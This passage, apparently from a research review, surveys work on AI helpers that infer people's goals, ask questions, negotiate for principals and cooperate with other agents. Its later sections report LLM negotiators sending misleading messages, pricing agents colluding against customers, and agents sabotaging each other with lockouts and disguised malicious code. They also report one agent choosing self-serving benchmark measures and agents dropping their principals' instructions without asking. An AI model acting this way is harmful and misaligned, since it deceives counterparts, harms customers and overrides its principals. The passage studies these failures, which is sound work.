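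| Helper | Share of the house finished | Recipient's building actions | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best variant of PPO rewarded the helper only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous because a helper might learn to stop the recipient from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

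The recipient in these tests was a program that imitates people. With a more accurate version of this program, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house, while a helper fine-tuned to copy an expert human assistant built 2.9 per cent. Real participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned helper and 4.0 for a human expert. Several were impressed that when a player made a correction by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke the other misplaced ones too.

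*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with proven performance for assistance games that the same pair plays repeatedly. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policies would have achieved. Any shortfall from that level, averaged per round, shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, though particular games may still allow much better results.

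### Watching first, then helping

Household tasks have been a common test of goal inference. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) had a helper watch the recipient do a chore once in a simulated apartment, then help with the same chore in a different apartment. Each goal consisted of two to eight conditions, such as two plates on the dinner table. The benchmark had 1,011 training tasks and two sets of 100 test tasks. An attempt failed if it took more than 250 steps.

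In the first test set, each goal involved one kind of chore. According to *Watch-And-Help*, 85 per cent of the conditions that the helper inferred were correct, and it found 96 per cent of the true ones. Both figures rose to 99 per cent when it had a record of the recipient's actions. In the second set, goals mixed two kinds of chore, and the figures fell to 68 and 64 per cent. The recipient finished 95.4 per cent of those tasks alone but only 88.6 per cent with the helper. When the helper worked well, the average speedup was 0.21. At that rate, a task that takes 121 steps alone takes 100 with help.

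A helper with a randomly chosen goal kept undoing the recipient's work, and the two came into conflict in 40 per cent of episodes. People coped with this helper better than the simulated recipient did. When they noticed the helper was working against them, they turned to another part of the task, while the simulated recipient kept competing over the same object.

### Helping while still watching

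In a real home, the helper would rarely get a full demonstration first. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), the helper therefore infers the goal during the task, from 661 possible goals across five kinds of chore. A neural network proposes 20 goals, and a planner predicts what the recipient would do next under each. The helper drops a goal if the recipient does something that isn't in the plan predicted for it. It proposes new goals when none are left or the predictions run out.

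The helper then looks for a subgoal that is useful under many of the remaining goals. A subgoal's score is mainly the probability that the recipient needs it times the steps the helper would save, minus the steps the helper would take. Suppose the recipient has picked up forks and will probably want a plate, but could be laying either of two tables. Putting a plate on the kitchen table would take the recipient 30 steps and the helper 10, a saving of 20. The probability that this is needed is 0.5, so it scores 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0. Handing the plate to the recipient would save 17 steps, take the helper 8 and be useful with probability 0.95, so it scores 0.95 × 17 − 8, or about 8. The helper therefore hands over the plate and lets the recipient decide where it goes. Another term in the score leads the helper to put back things that turn out to be unnecessary.

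NOPA gave the largest speedup of any helper that did not know the true goal. A helper that knew the goal had a speedup of 1.29, meaning that tasks took 44 per cent as long as they did without help. The helpers that Puig and colleagues tested with real people ranked in the same order, though only ten people took part.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues returned to the same household challenge with language models. Their method, MindZero, trains a model to list several possible goals with probabilities, using only recordings of behaviour, without labels of the true goal. The model gets more reward when the goals it lists are plausible and make the observed actions likely, and it gets a bonus for spreading probability across them. In the example with the two doors, after two steps to the left, answering "left" with certainty scores −1.41 and answering 50–50 scores −1.56. The correct posterior, which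 gives "left" a probability of 0.84, gets the highest possible score, −1.24.

| Model estimating the goal | Speedup in simulated households |
|---|---|
| None, goal picked at random | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero | 19.1% |

The larger models have since been superseded, and Zhang and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning so that they could respond in time. The result shows that a small model can learn this skill with little compute, but it is weak evidence of how well today's best models would do. When 12 people took the recipient's place, the speedup was 19.7 per cent with the trained model and 23.4 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures can't be compared with NOPA's 1.29, because NOPA's helper could see the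 whole apartment and MindZero's could not.

### Where inference goes wrong

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If the coffee machine and the printer are both at the end of one corridor, each step along it is equally likely under either goal, so a helper that starts with a probability of one half for each goal stays at one half however long it watches. A reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is then optimal.

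This ambiguity is harmless while the remaining goals all require the same help, but it can matter when the environment changes. Someone who always takes the stairs may like the exercise or may find the lift too slow. A helper that has repaired the lift needs to know which reason applies. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to inverse reinforcement learning in general, because an AI system changes the environment in which it inferred the reward. It also objects that assistance games model uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that the person has one.

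The recipient's best behaviour also depends on how the helper will respond. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the recipient makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot helper watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the recipient and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a recipient working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the recipient instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The recipient gives up 0.02 on its own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. It should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

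A helper that assumes the recipient acts as if alone would conclude from this that θ is exactly 0.5. The mistake is harmless here, but in general the helper can't interpret an action without knowing how the recipient expects the helper to react. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the helper infers from an action depends on the recipient's entire policy, including what the recipient would have done with other goals. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the recipient also deliberately taught the helper, and the helper did better when it treated the recipient's actions as teaching.

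The helper can also go wrong if the true goal is missing from its list. Suppose the recipient in the hall wants to look out of a window beside the left door. It walks left as reliably as if it wanted the door, so after three steps the helper is 93 per cent sure that it wants the door, and more steps to the left make the helper surer. Du and colleagues' goal-inference helper often failed in this way when its list left out the true goal.

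Newer methods try to avoid a fixed list of possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model write candidate goals in plain words and revise them during a conversation. This produced behaviour closer to users' preferences than relying on the conversation alone, but it required many more calls to the model. An open list can also include implausible goals that fit almost any behaviour. For example, a goal that includes every object in the kitchen makes any action look purposeful, so Zhang and colleagues used a language model to give implausible goals a low prior probability. Without this step, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 17.0 per cent.

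The helper may also misjudge how rational the recipient is. Suppose a recipient in the hall steps towards the right door 70 per cent of the time. A helper that believes the figure is 90 per cent will commit after a single step. It will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and its help will be worth 1 on average, less than the 4 it could have had from clearing the floor. A helper that believes the figure is 55 per cent will wait for a lead of seven steps, and the recipient may arrive before then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a navigation task, where a robot learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly reliable but not perfect.

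Some recipients don't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a recipient that repeatedly picks from several options while still learning how good each one is. A helper that treated these exploratory picks as settled preferences could leave the recipient worse off than if it hadn't helped. Other recipients know what they want but aren't able to get it. In *Smart Help* (2024), simulated recipients differ in how high they can reach and how much they can lift, and the helper has to infer these abilities along with the goal. Otherwise, it could conclude that a person who leaves the top shelf alone because they can't reach it doesn't want anything on it.

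Data from real people can reduce such errors. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two simulated builders purely to maximise reward, and in five minutes they finished 96 and 97 per cent of a house, while real people finished 42 per cent. A model that combined planning with imitation of people finished 44 per cent and predicted people's individual actions far better. The imitation data came from only five people, so it may not represent other players well.

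### Hedging over several goals

Defenders of goal inference reply that most of the damage comes from acting on a single guess. A helper that keeps several goals in mind can start with help that suits all of them and become more specific as it gathers evidence. When Zhang and colleagues tested this by having their model name only its most likely goal, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent. The speedup was only 5.2 per cent when they removed the bonus for spreading probabilities, because the model became certain too early. Puig and colleagues found in the NOPA experiments that using several proposed goals worked better than using the single most likely one, and that the advantage was larger when the network had less training data and made more mistakes.

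A helper can act on its posterior by taking the action with the best expected result, or by picking a goal at random in proportion to its probability and acting as if that goal were certain. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared the two methods on puzzles with locked doors. In one puzzle where the inferred goals were inaccurate, taking the action with the best expected result failed, while picking a goal at random sometimes led the helper to unlock the right door. But random picking is a poor choice when mistakes do a lot of harm. In the hall, with both doors equally likely, random picking would lose 5 on average, while clearing the floor would gain 4.

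Hedging protects only against uncertainty the helper knows it has, so it fails when the posterior strongly favours the wrong goal, as with the window beside the left door. A helper could reserve some probability for "none of these", or ask the recipient before doing anything hard to undo. Even if it infers the recipient's goal correctly, it can't tell from that goal what bystanders want, which Yang and colleagues note is often unknown.

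### Comparisons with goal-agnostic help

Direct comparisons have had mixed results. On Du and colleagues' grid, inferring the goal was faster than empowerment when the list of goals was short and correct, but much less reliable otherwise. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that its goal-agnostic helper beat reward inference in all three of its kitchens. In the NOPA experiments, a baseline modelled on empowerment gave little speedup, which Puig and colleagues take as evidence that effective help requires inferring the goal.

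That conclusion is too broad, since their baseline didn't measure empowerment. It drew 20 goals at random, planned for each, and worked on the subgoal that came up most often. If it drew every distinct goal with equal probability, about 95 per cent of its draws were for filling the dishwasher or the fridge, which would be little help to someone laying a table. The result shows that a helper can't serve hundreds of goals well by working on the most common subgoal, but not how a helper trained to raise the recipient's choice or influence would have done.

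The tasks also favour one approach or the other. On Du and colleagues' grid, moving the blocks is useful for almost any goal. In the household tasks, the recipient can already get around and needs help fetching particular objects, so the helper has to know which ones. The Minecraft game contains both kinds of work, since digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the plan and adding the final decorations requires a lot. It would be a good place to compare the two approaches, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a helper based on empowerment or choice.

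## Asking about goals and settling conflicts

If a helper has watched the recipient and still can't tell which door it wants, the helper can ask. Asking takes the recipient's time, and the recipient may give a wrong answer, or even lie if its interests differ from the helper's.

### When a question is worth its cost

Information is worth something only if it can change a decision. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) traces this principle to work by Howard in 1966. In the earlier example of the recipient in the hall, holding the door it wants is worth 10, holding the other door is worth −20, and clearing the floor is worth 4. If both doors are equally likely, a helper that doesn't ask clears the floor and gets 4. If it asks and the recipient answers truthfully, it holds the right door and gets 10. The question is worth 6, so the helper should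 ask if asking lowers the payoff by less than that.

Suppose instead that the answer is right only 75 per cent of the time, perhaps because the helper often mishears. Holding the door named in the answer would be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, less than the 4 from clearing the floor. The helper needs a probability of 0.8 before holding a door, so it clears the floor whatever it hears, and the question is worth nothing. If the doors are equally likely, an answer that is right with probability q is worth 30q − 24, or zero if that is negative. For example, an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 3.

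These values depend on what the helper has already seen. The table is based on the assumption that mistakes in the answer are unrelated to how the recipient walks.

| Steps to the left so far | Value without asking | Worth of a truthful answer | Worth of an answer that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

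Before the recipient moves, the unreliable answer doesn't make the helper sure enough to act. After three steps to the left, even the answer "right" leaves the left door with a probability of 0.81, so the helper ignores it. The answer is useful only between these points, when it can change the helper's decision. Asking twice can also help. Two answers that are each right 75 per cent of the time agree in five cases out of eight, and when they agree the helper is 90 per cent sure, which makes the pair worth about 1.9. But a recipient that misunderstood the question the first time will probably misunderstand it again, and then the second answer adds little.

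The helper also has to ask about the right thing. If the coffee machine and the printer are both behind the left door, asking which one the recipient wants doesn't help the helper decide which door to hold. Even an interview can miss a fact that matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them again. One agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one they already owned, a mistake that one question before the purchase could have prevented.

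### Why a recipient might misreport

The recipient in the hall has no reason to lie, because it gains when the helper holds the right door. That changes if others also need the helper's time. Suppose a recipient needs between zero and ten hours of help, with every amount equally likely. The helper wants to give exactly what the recipient needs and keep the rest for others, while the recipient would like one hour more than it needs. If the helper believed every request, a recipient that needed four hours would ask for five. If the helper subtracted an hour to allow for this, the recipient would ask for six, so the helper can't rely on any exact figure.

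Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that take no effort to send and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey rough information when interests are partly opposed. In this example, the recipient can credibly say "a little" if it needs less than three hours and "a lot" if it needs more. The helper then gives the average of the range it was told, either 1.5 or 6.5 hours. A recipient that needs exactly three hours would like four, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so it has no preference between the messages, and every other recipient prefers the honest one.

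How much detail gets through depends on how far apart the two agents' interests are. If the recipient wanted only half an hour too much, it could credibly use three categories instead of two. If it wanted 2.5 hours too much or more, nothing it said would be informative. (These figures assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred number of hours.)

Bargaining over a price gives both sides even less reason to be honest, because each dollar one side gains comes from the other. Buyers understate the most they would pay and sellers overstate the least they would accept, so some deals that would benefit both fall through. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private, no set of rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade while also keeping participation voluntary and giving neither side a reason to lie.

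### Giving the recipient a reason to be honest

Verification is the most direct remedy. If the helper can see afterwards how long the work took, it can catch exaggerated requests, and it needn't check every one. Suppose it checks one in four, and a recipient caught lying gains nothing and incurs a penalty. Lying then leaves the recipient worse off on average as long as the penalty is more than three times the gain from an undetected lie.

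Reputation works through later encounters. Suppose a lie gains the recipient 1 now but loses it 0.2 in every later round because the helper stops believing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss is worth 0.2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8, so the recipient does better by being honest. If the discount factor is 0.8, the loss is only 0.8 and lying is the better choice. Reputation therefore works only if agents expect to keep meeting and lies are discovered. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a plan for research on populations of AI agents, draws a similar lesson from human societies, that cooperation is easier to sustain when others see who fails to do their share and there are consequences. It adds that the punisher usually loses something too.

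Reputation may be weaker among AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that agents have no reputation to lose when they enter a market, and that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will. A reputation system would probably have to track operators instead of agents.

A recipient may also be willing to disclose something if nobody can use it against them. Yang and Nyarko tested a form of this with people, using an idea Raiffa proposed in 1985. Two parties first reach a deal in the usual way. Each then talks confidentially to an intermediary, which proposes a new deal that replaces the old one only if both accept. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick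 sale too.

In the experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. Of the 344 participants, 319 reached an agreement. In half of the experiment, one language model agent then interviewed each side and another drafted a proposal from the two interviews. Both agents were based on GPT-4.1, and neither could see the participants' confidential instructions. Pairs adopted the proposal 87 per cent of the time. It rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the participants had not thought of including. Satisfaction with the final agreement was 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than among pairs that kept their original deal.

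Earlier attempts did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, software calculated improved deals from preferences people had entered before negotiating, and only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Interviewing people after the deal, when their preferences were up to date, may explain part of the difference. The comparison pairs had no interview, though, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from being listened to. Because the new proposal divides any new gains, a party could also still exaggerate how much it dislikes a term to get more in return.

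### Language models with private price limits

Several studies in 2026 put language models on both sides of a negotiation. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a private maximum price, and the seller had a private minimum. In every round, both named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

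In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only the range in which its opponent's limit lay. The less informed agent took most of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits. This happened with all five models, each of which played against itself in 80 trials per condition. Standard theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the surplus.

| Model | Share of the surplus for an informed seller | Share for an informed buyer |
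|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Uninformed agents did well because they opened with extreme offers. For example, a buyer that knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 may open at $1.30 when the true limit is $1.80. The uninformed agent's first offer was beyond what its opponent could accept in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both agents knew everything. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible.

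The informed agents did try to mislead. Another language model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true, and the five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a seller willing to accept as little as $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The misleading messages did not get the informed agents a larger share, but they would still be a problem for a helper that relied on them.

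Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the algorithm, and with one algorithm the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although lying was not part of the reward. When the model was trained in both roles together, it closed fewer deals, and up to 14 per cent of the available surplus was lost. Training an agent only to maximise its principal's profit can therefore leave both sides worse off.

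The experiments had some favourable conditions. A mutually beneficial price always existed, and the agents never met again, so reputation played no part. The uninformed agent's advantage also did not appear with the untrained Qwen3-8B, so it may depend on the model. In the game that *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines, neither side knows at the start whether any price would suit both, so they have to find out as they negotiate. In theory, delay matters more in that situation, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) explains in its review of bargaining in supply chains. A seller that turns down a low offer and waits gives up something real, which makes its high minimum price more believable than if it had only stated it.

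### Trading for people with real belongings

Project Deal tested negotiation with real preferences. After the interviews, the agents, each with $100 to spend, posted listings, haggled and agreed on trades in a chat channel. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, 69 agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

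Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for research. In two of the four markets, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

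The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A principal's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether an agent bargained well. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

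### Deciding which source to believe

In August 2026, Anthropic published a set of experiments on how Claude agents interact. Two of them concern how agents judge what others tell them.

In the first, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts that each report on part of the world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so it can work this out. If two scouts disagree about a road, the listener knows that one is wrong but not which. When a third scout reports on the same road, the odd one out is probably the liar, and the listener can then discount that scout's reports about roads no other scout has seen.

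Anthropic compared the models with a policy of trusting every scout and a policy of ignoring the liar once two other scouts contradict it. Newer models came closer to the second, better policy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, stayed about 85 per cent accurate in choosing routes, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

The second experiment tested whether agents believe a lone source who is right. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts they all have favour the worse option, but facts that only one agent has should lead the group to the better one. For example, all four might know that one house is cheaper, but only one might have the survey that found its foundations failing. That agent has to realise its fact matters and mention it, and the others have to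 change their minds.

| | Groups that chose the better option |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 85% |
| Other Claude models | 17 to 36% |
| A single agent with all the facts | nearly 100% |

Each model played 400 episodes. After discussing the evidence, most models' groups did worse than if they had tossed one coin for the whole group, which would have been right half the time. The single agent's near-perfect score shows that the models could weigh the facts once they had them. The groups failed to share the facts or to act on them, much as o3 failed to pass on what its teammates needed in Yadav and colleagues' revenue game.

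Making the agents more sceptical would help with the lying scout but hurt in the group discussion, because the lone agent with the decisive fact would find it harder to persuade the others. Making them more trusting would do the reverse. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation. A helper that asks questions likewise needs to estimate how reliable each recipient's answers are, rather than trust all recipients equally.

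### When agents can talk to each other

Five more of Anthropic's experiments show that a message channel can help, but its effect depends on the agents' goals.

Agents benefited most clearly when they shared a goal and could work separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review each other's findings. Agents based on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. Besides sharing a forum, the group could search wherever it liked, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the agents working alone. Within the assigned areas, the two methods found about as many flaws per token.

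Working on the same files was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game, and every version was bad. Agents based on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, kept proposing conflicting changes, most of which they abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

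Agents that needed the same resource got in each other's way when they couldn't communicate. In one run, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity checked the queue 30 times a second. They made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's approach would have been reasonable if the others had not done the same, but agents based on one model tend to make the same choices. Communication did not always fix this. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if they all cooperate, the agents all defected at the same time even though they could talk.

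In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. They used their communication channel to raise prices, and by the third round they had agreed on a minimum price. When Anthropic removed the channel, they still coordinated at the customers' expense by reading the public listings and matching each other's prices to the penny.

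### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the experiment with the sharpest conflict, Anthropic ran three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine, but one had instructions to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of six Claude models. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

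Each agent soon found that something kept undoing its work. The most likely innocent explanation was that another agent had different instructions, but the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' by shutting down each other's programs, locking each other out of the system and planting malicious code, some of it disguised. This retaliation really was hostile, so it gave each agent more reason to believe its original, mistaken assumption.

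An agent can make this mistake when it infers another agent's goal from a list that leaves out the true one. If it considers only "wants to help me" and "wants to stop me", it will treat every overwritten file as evidence of the second and become more certain each time. It also needs to consider "wants something else that happens to conflict with mine". Asking the other agent what it was trying to do would have taken very little effort and could have changed the decisions that followed.

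Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, and the remaining runs never settled.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98 per cent in a truce |
| Sonnet 5 | The next-highest share of truces |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
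| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |

In many of the truces, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One agent based on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

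The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, and Anthropic counted these runs as truces. The Mythos models often locked the others out before trying anything more constructive. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative and may resort to force sooner. It attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

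The experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, notes that the researchers chose contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the system, two conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary use. The agents were also all copies of one model. A Claude agent might find an agent from another company harder to predict or negotiate with, though the two would also be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

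### Settling by contest

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict without human help by agreeing to write the program in all three languages, measure each version's performance, and keep the best one. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it was picking measures to suit itself. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program.

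In doing so, they also abandoned their principals' instructions. The principals who had asked for Go and TypeScript got Rust instead, and nobody had asked them whether they agreed to a contest or cared about performance. One might have wanted TypeScript to match the rest of the company's code, in which case a faster Rust program was no use.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, since the program could end up in only one language and at least two principals were bound to be disappointed. A contest also does less damage than sabotage. But the agents could have given the principals a say in which instructions to drop. An agent may need authority to make small concessions on its own, since a person who had to approve every one might as well do the job. Abandoning the whole task is a much larger concession, and here the answer to a question would have decided what all three agents did next. The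 truces in which the agents stopped and asked for a person left that decision open.

A designer can also prevent some conflicts. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends limits on what agents may use, fixed conditions for stopping and calling a person, and a check on the finished work by someone other than the agents that did it. It also advises against giving agents administrator rights. Without those rights, the agents could not have locked each other out. Appointing a leader is not enough by itself. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic told one agent it was the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. According to the commentary, the leader had no power to cancel work or control budgets. A coordinator with that power could have chosen one language before any of the three agents began.

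## Training a helper for unfamiliar partners

The three agents that fought over one program were copies of the same model. In ordinary use, a helper will often meet agents that other people built, and it can't train with them first. It may not know how they behave or what they want.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game that involves only the first kind of ignorance. A red agent and a blue agent share a grid with two green squares, and both earn points while they stand on different green squares. Each knows what the other wants, but one pair may learn in training that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. If the first pair's red agent then plays with the second pair's blue agent, both go up and earn nothing. The second kind can also occur alone, as with the recipient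 whose every step leads towards both the coffee machine and the printer.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Most research on unfamiliar partners is called ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can work with teammates it has never met. One of their examples is a group of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training. To compare two agents, Stone and colleagues propose removing a random member from a competent team and trying each agent in its place. They repeat this with many teams and tasks, and count the agent with the higher total score as the better teammate.

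*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the field. The agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent in training can't change its teammates' policies, and all the agents share an objective. Teammates may also have extra goals, as long as these don't conflict with the shared one. In practice, the vast majority of work gives every agent the same reward, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026).

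Methods for predicting a partner's behaviour therefore carry over to helping, but a helper can't use the same training signal. An agent with a shared reward can learn from its own score, while a helper never sees the recipient's score. In a simulator, the designer can solve this by writing the partners' reward functions and training the helper on them without letting it observe them. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with the blueprints of their Minecraft houses. After training, the helper has to work with real partners whose reward functions nobody has specified.

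### Beliefs about types of partner

A common way to deal with an unknown partner is to list several types, each a complete guess at how a partner might act. The helper updates its belief in each type by the same rule it uses for goals. A type can combine a skill level with a goal, as in this kitchen example.

| | Fast cook, wants soup | Slow cook, wants soup | Fast cook, wants salad |
|---|---|---|---|
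| Chance of fetching an onion in a given minute | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one minute without an onion | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| After two minutes without an onion | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The helper soon rules out the fast soup cook, but it can't tell whether its partner is a slow soup cook who needs someone to fetch onions or a cook with a different goal who needs someone to wash lettuce. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) therefore treats identifying the task and identifying the teammate as separate parts of the problem.

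A helper can also predict its partner by asking what it would do if it had the partner's goal. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind by Raileanu and colleagues. The helper has one policy that takes a goal as an input. It runs this policy on the partner's situation with each candidate goal in turn, and picks the goal that makes the partner's actions most probable under that policy. The helper therefore doesn't need to learn a separate model of the partner.

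The method works best when the two agents are alike. Suppose the helper sees its partner, which has wheels, pass the stairs on its way to the lift. The helper itself would take the stairs 90 per cent of the time if it wanted something on the next floor, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If it initially thought the partner was equally likely to want to go up or not, it now puts the chance at only about 10 per cent, because it assumes the partner would act as it does.

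### Building a population of partners

The simplest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) explains that self-play produces brittle and stubborn partners, because the agents only have to coordinate with themselves. Its remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. In the game with the green squares, the new agent would probably meet both conventions. Its training partners also include copies of the self-play agents saved early in training, which are less skilled.

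Language models may have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that companies will train copies of a model to coordinate with each other, but describes coordination between agents from different companies with competing interests as much less certain. Training copies together is a form of self-play, so it could produce conventions that other agents don't share.

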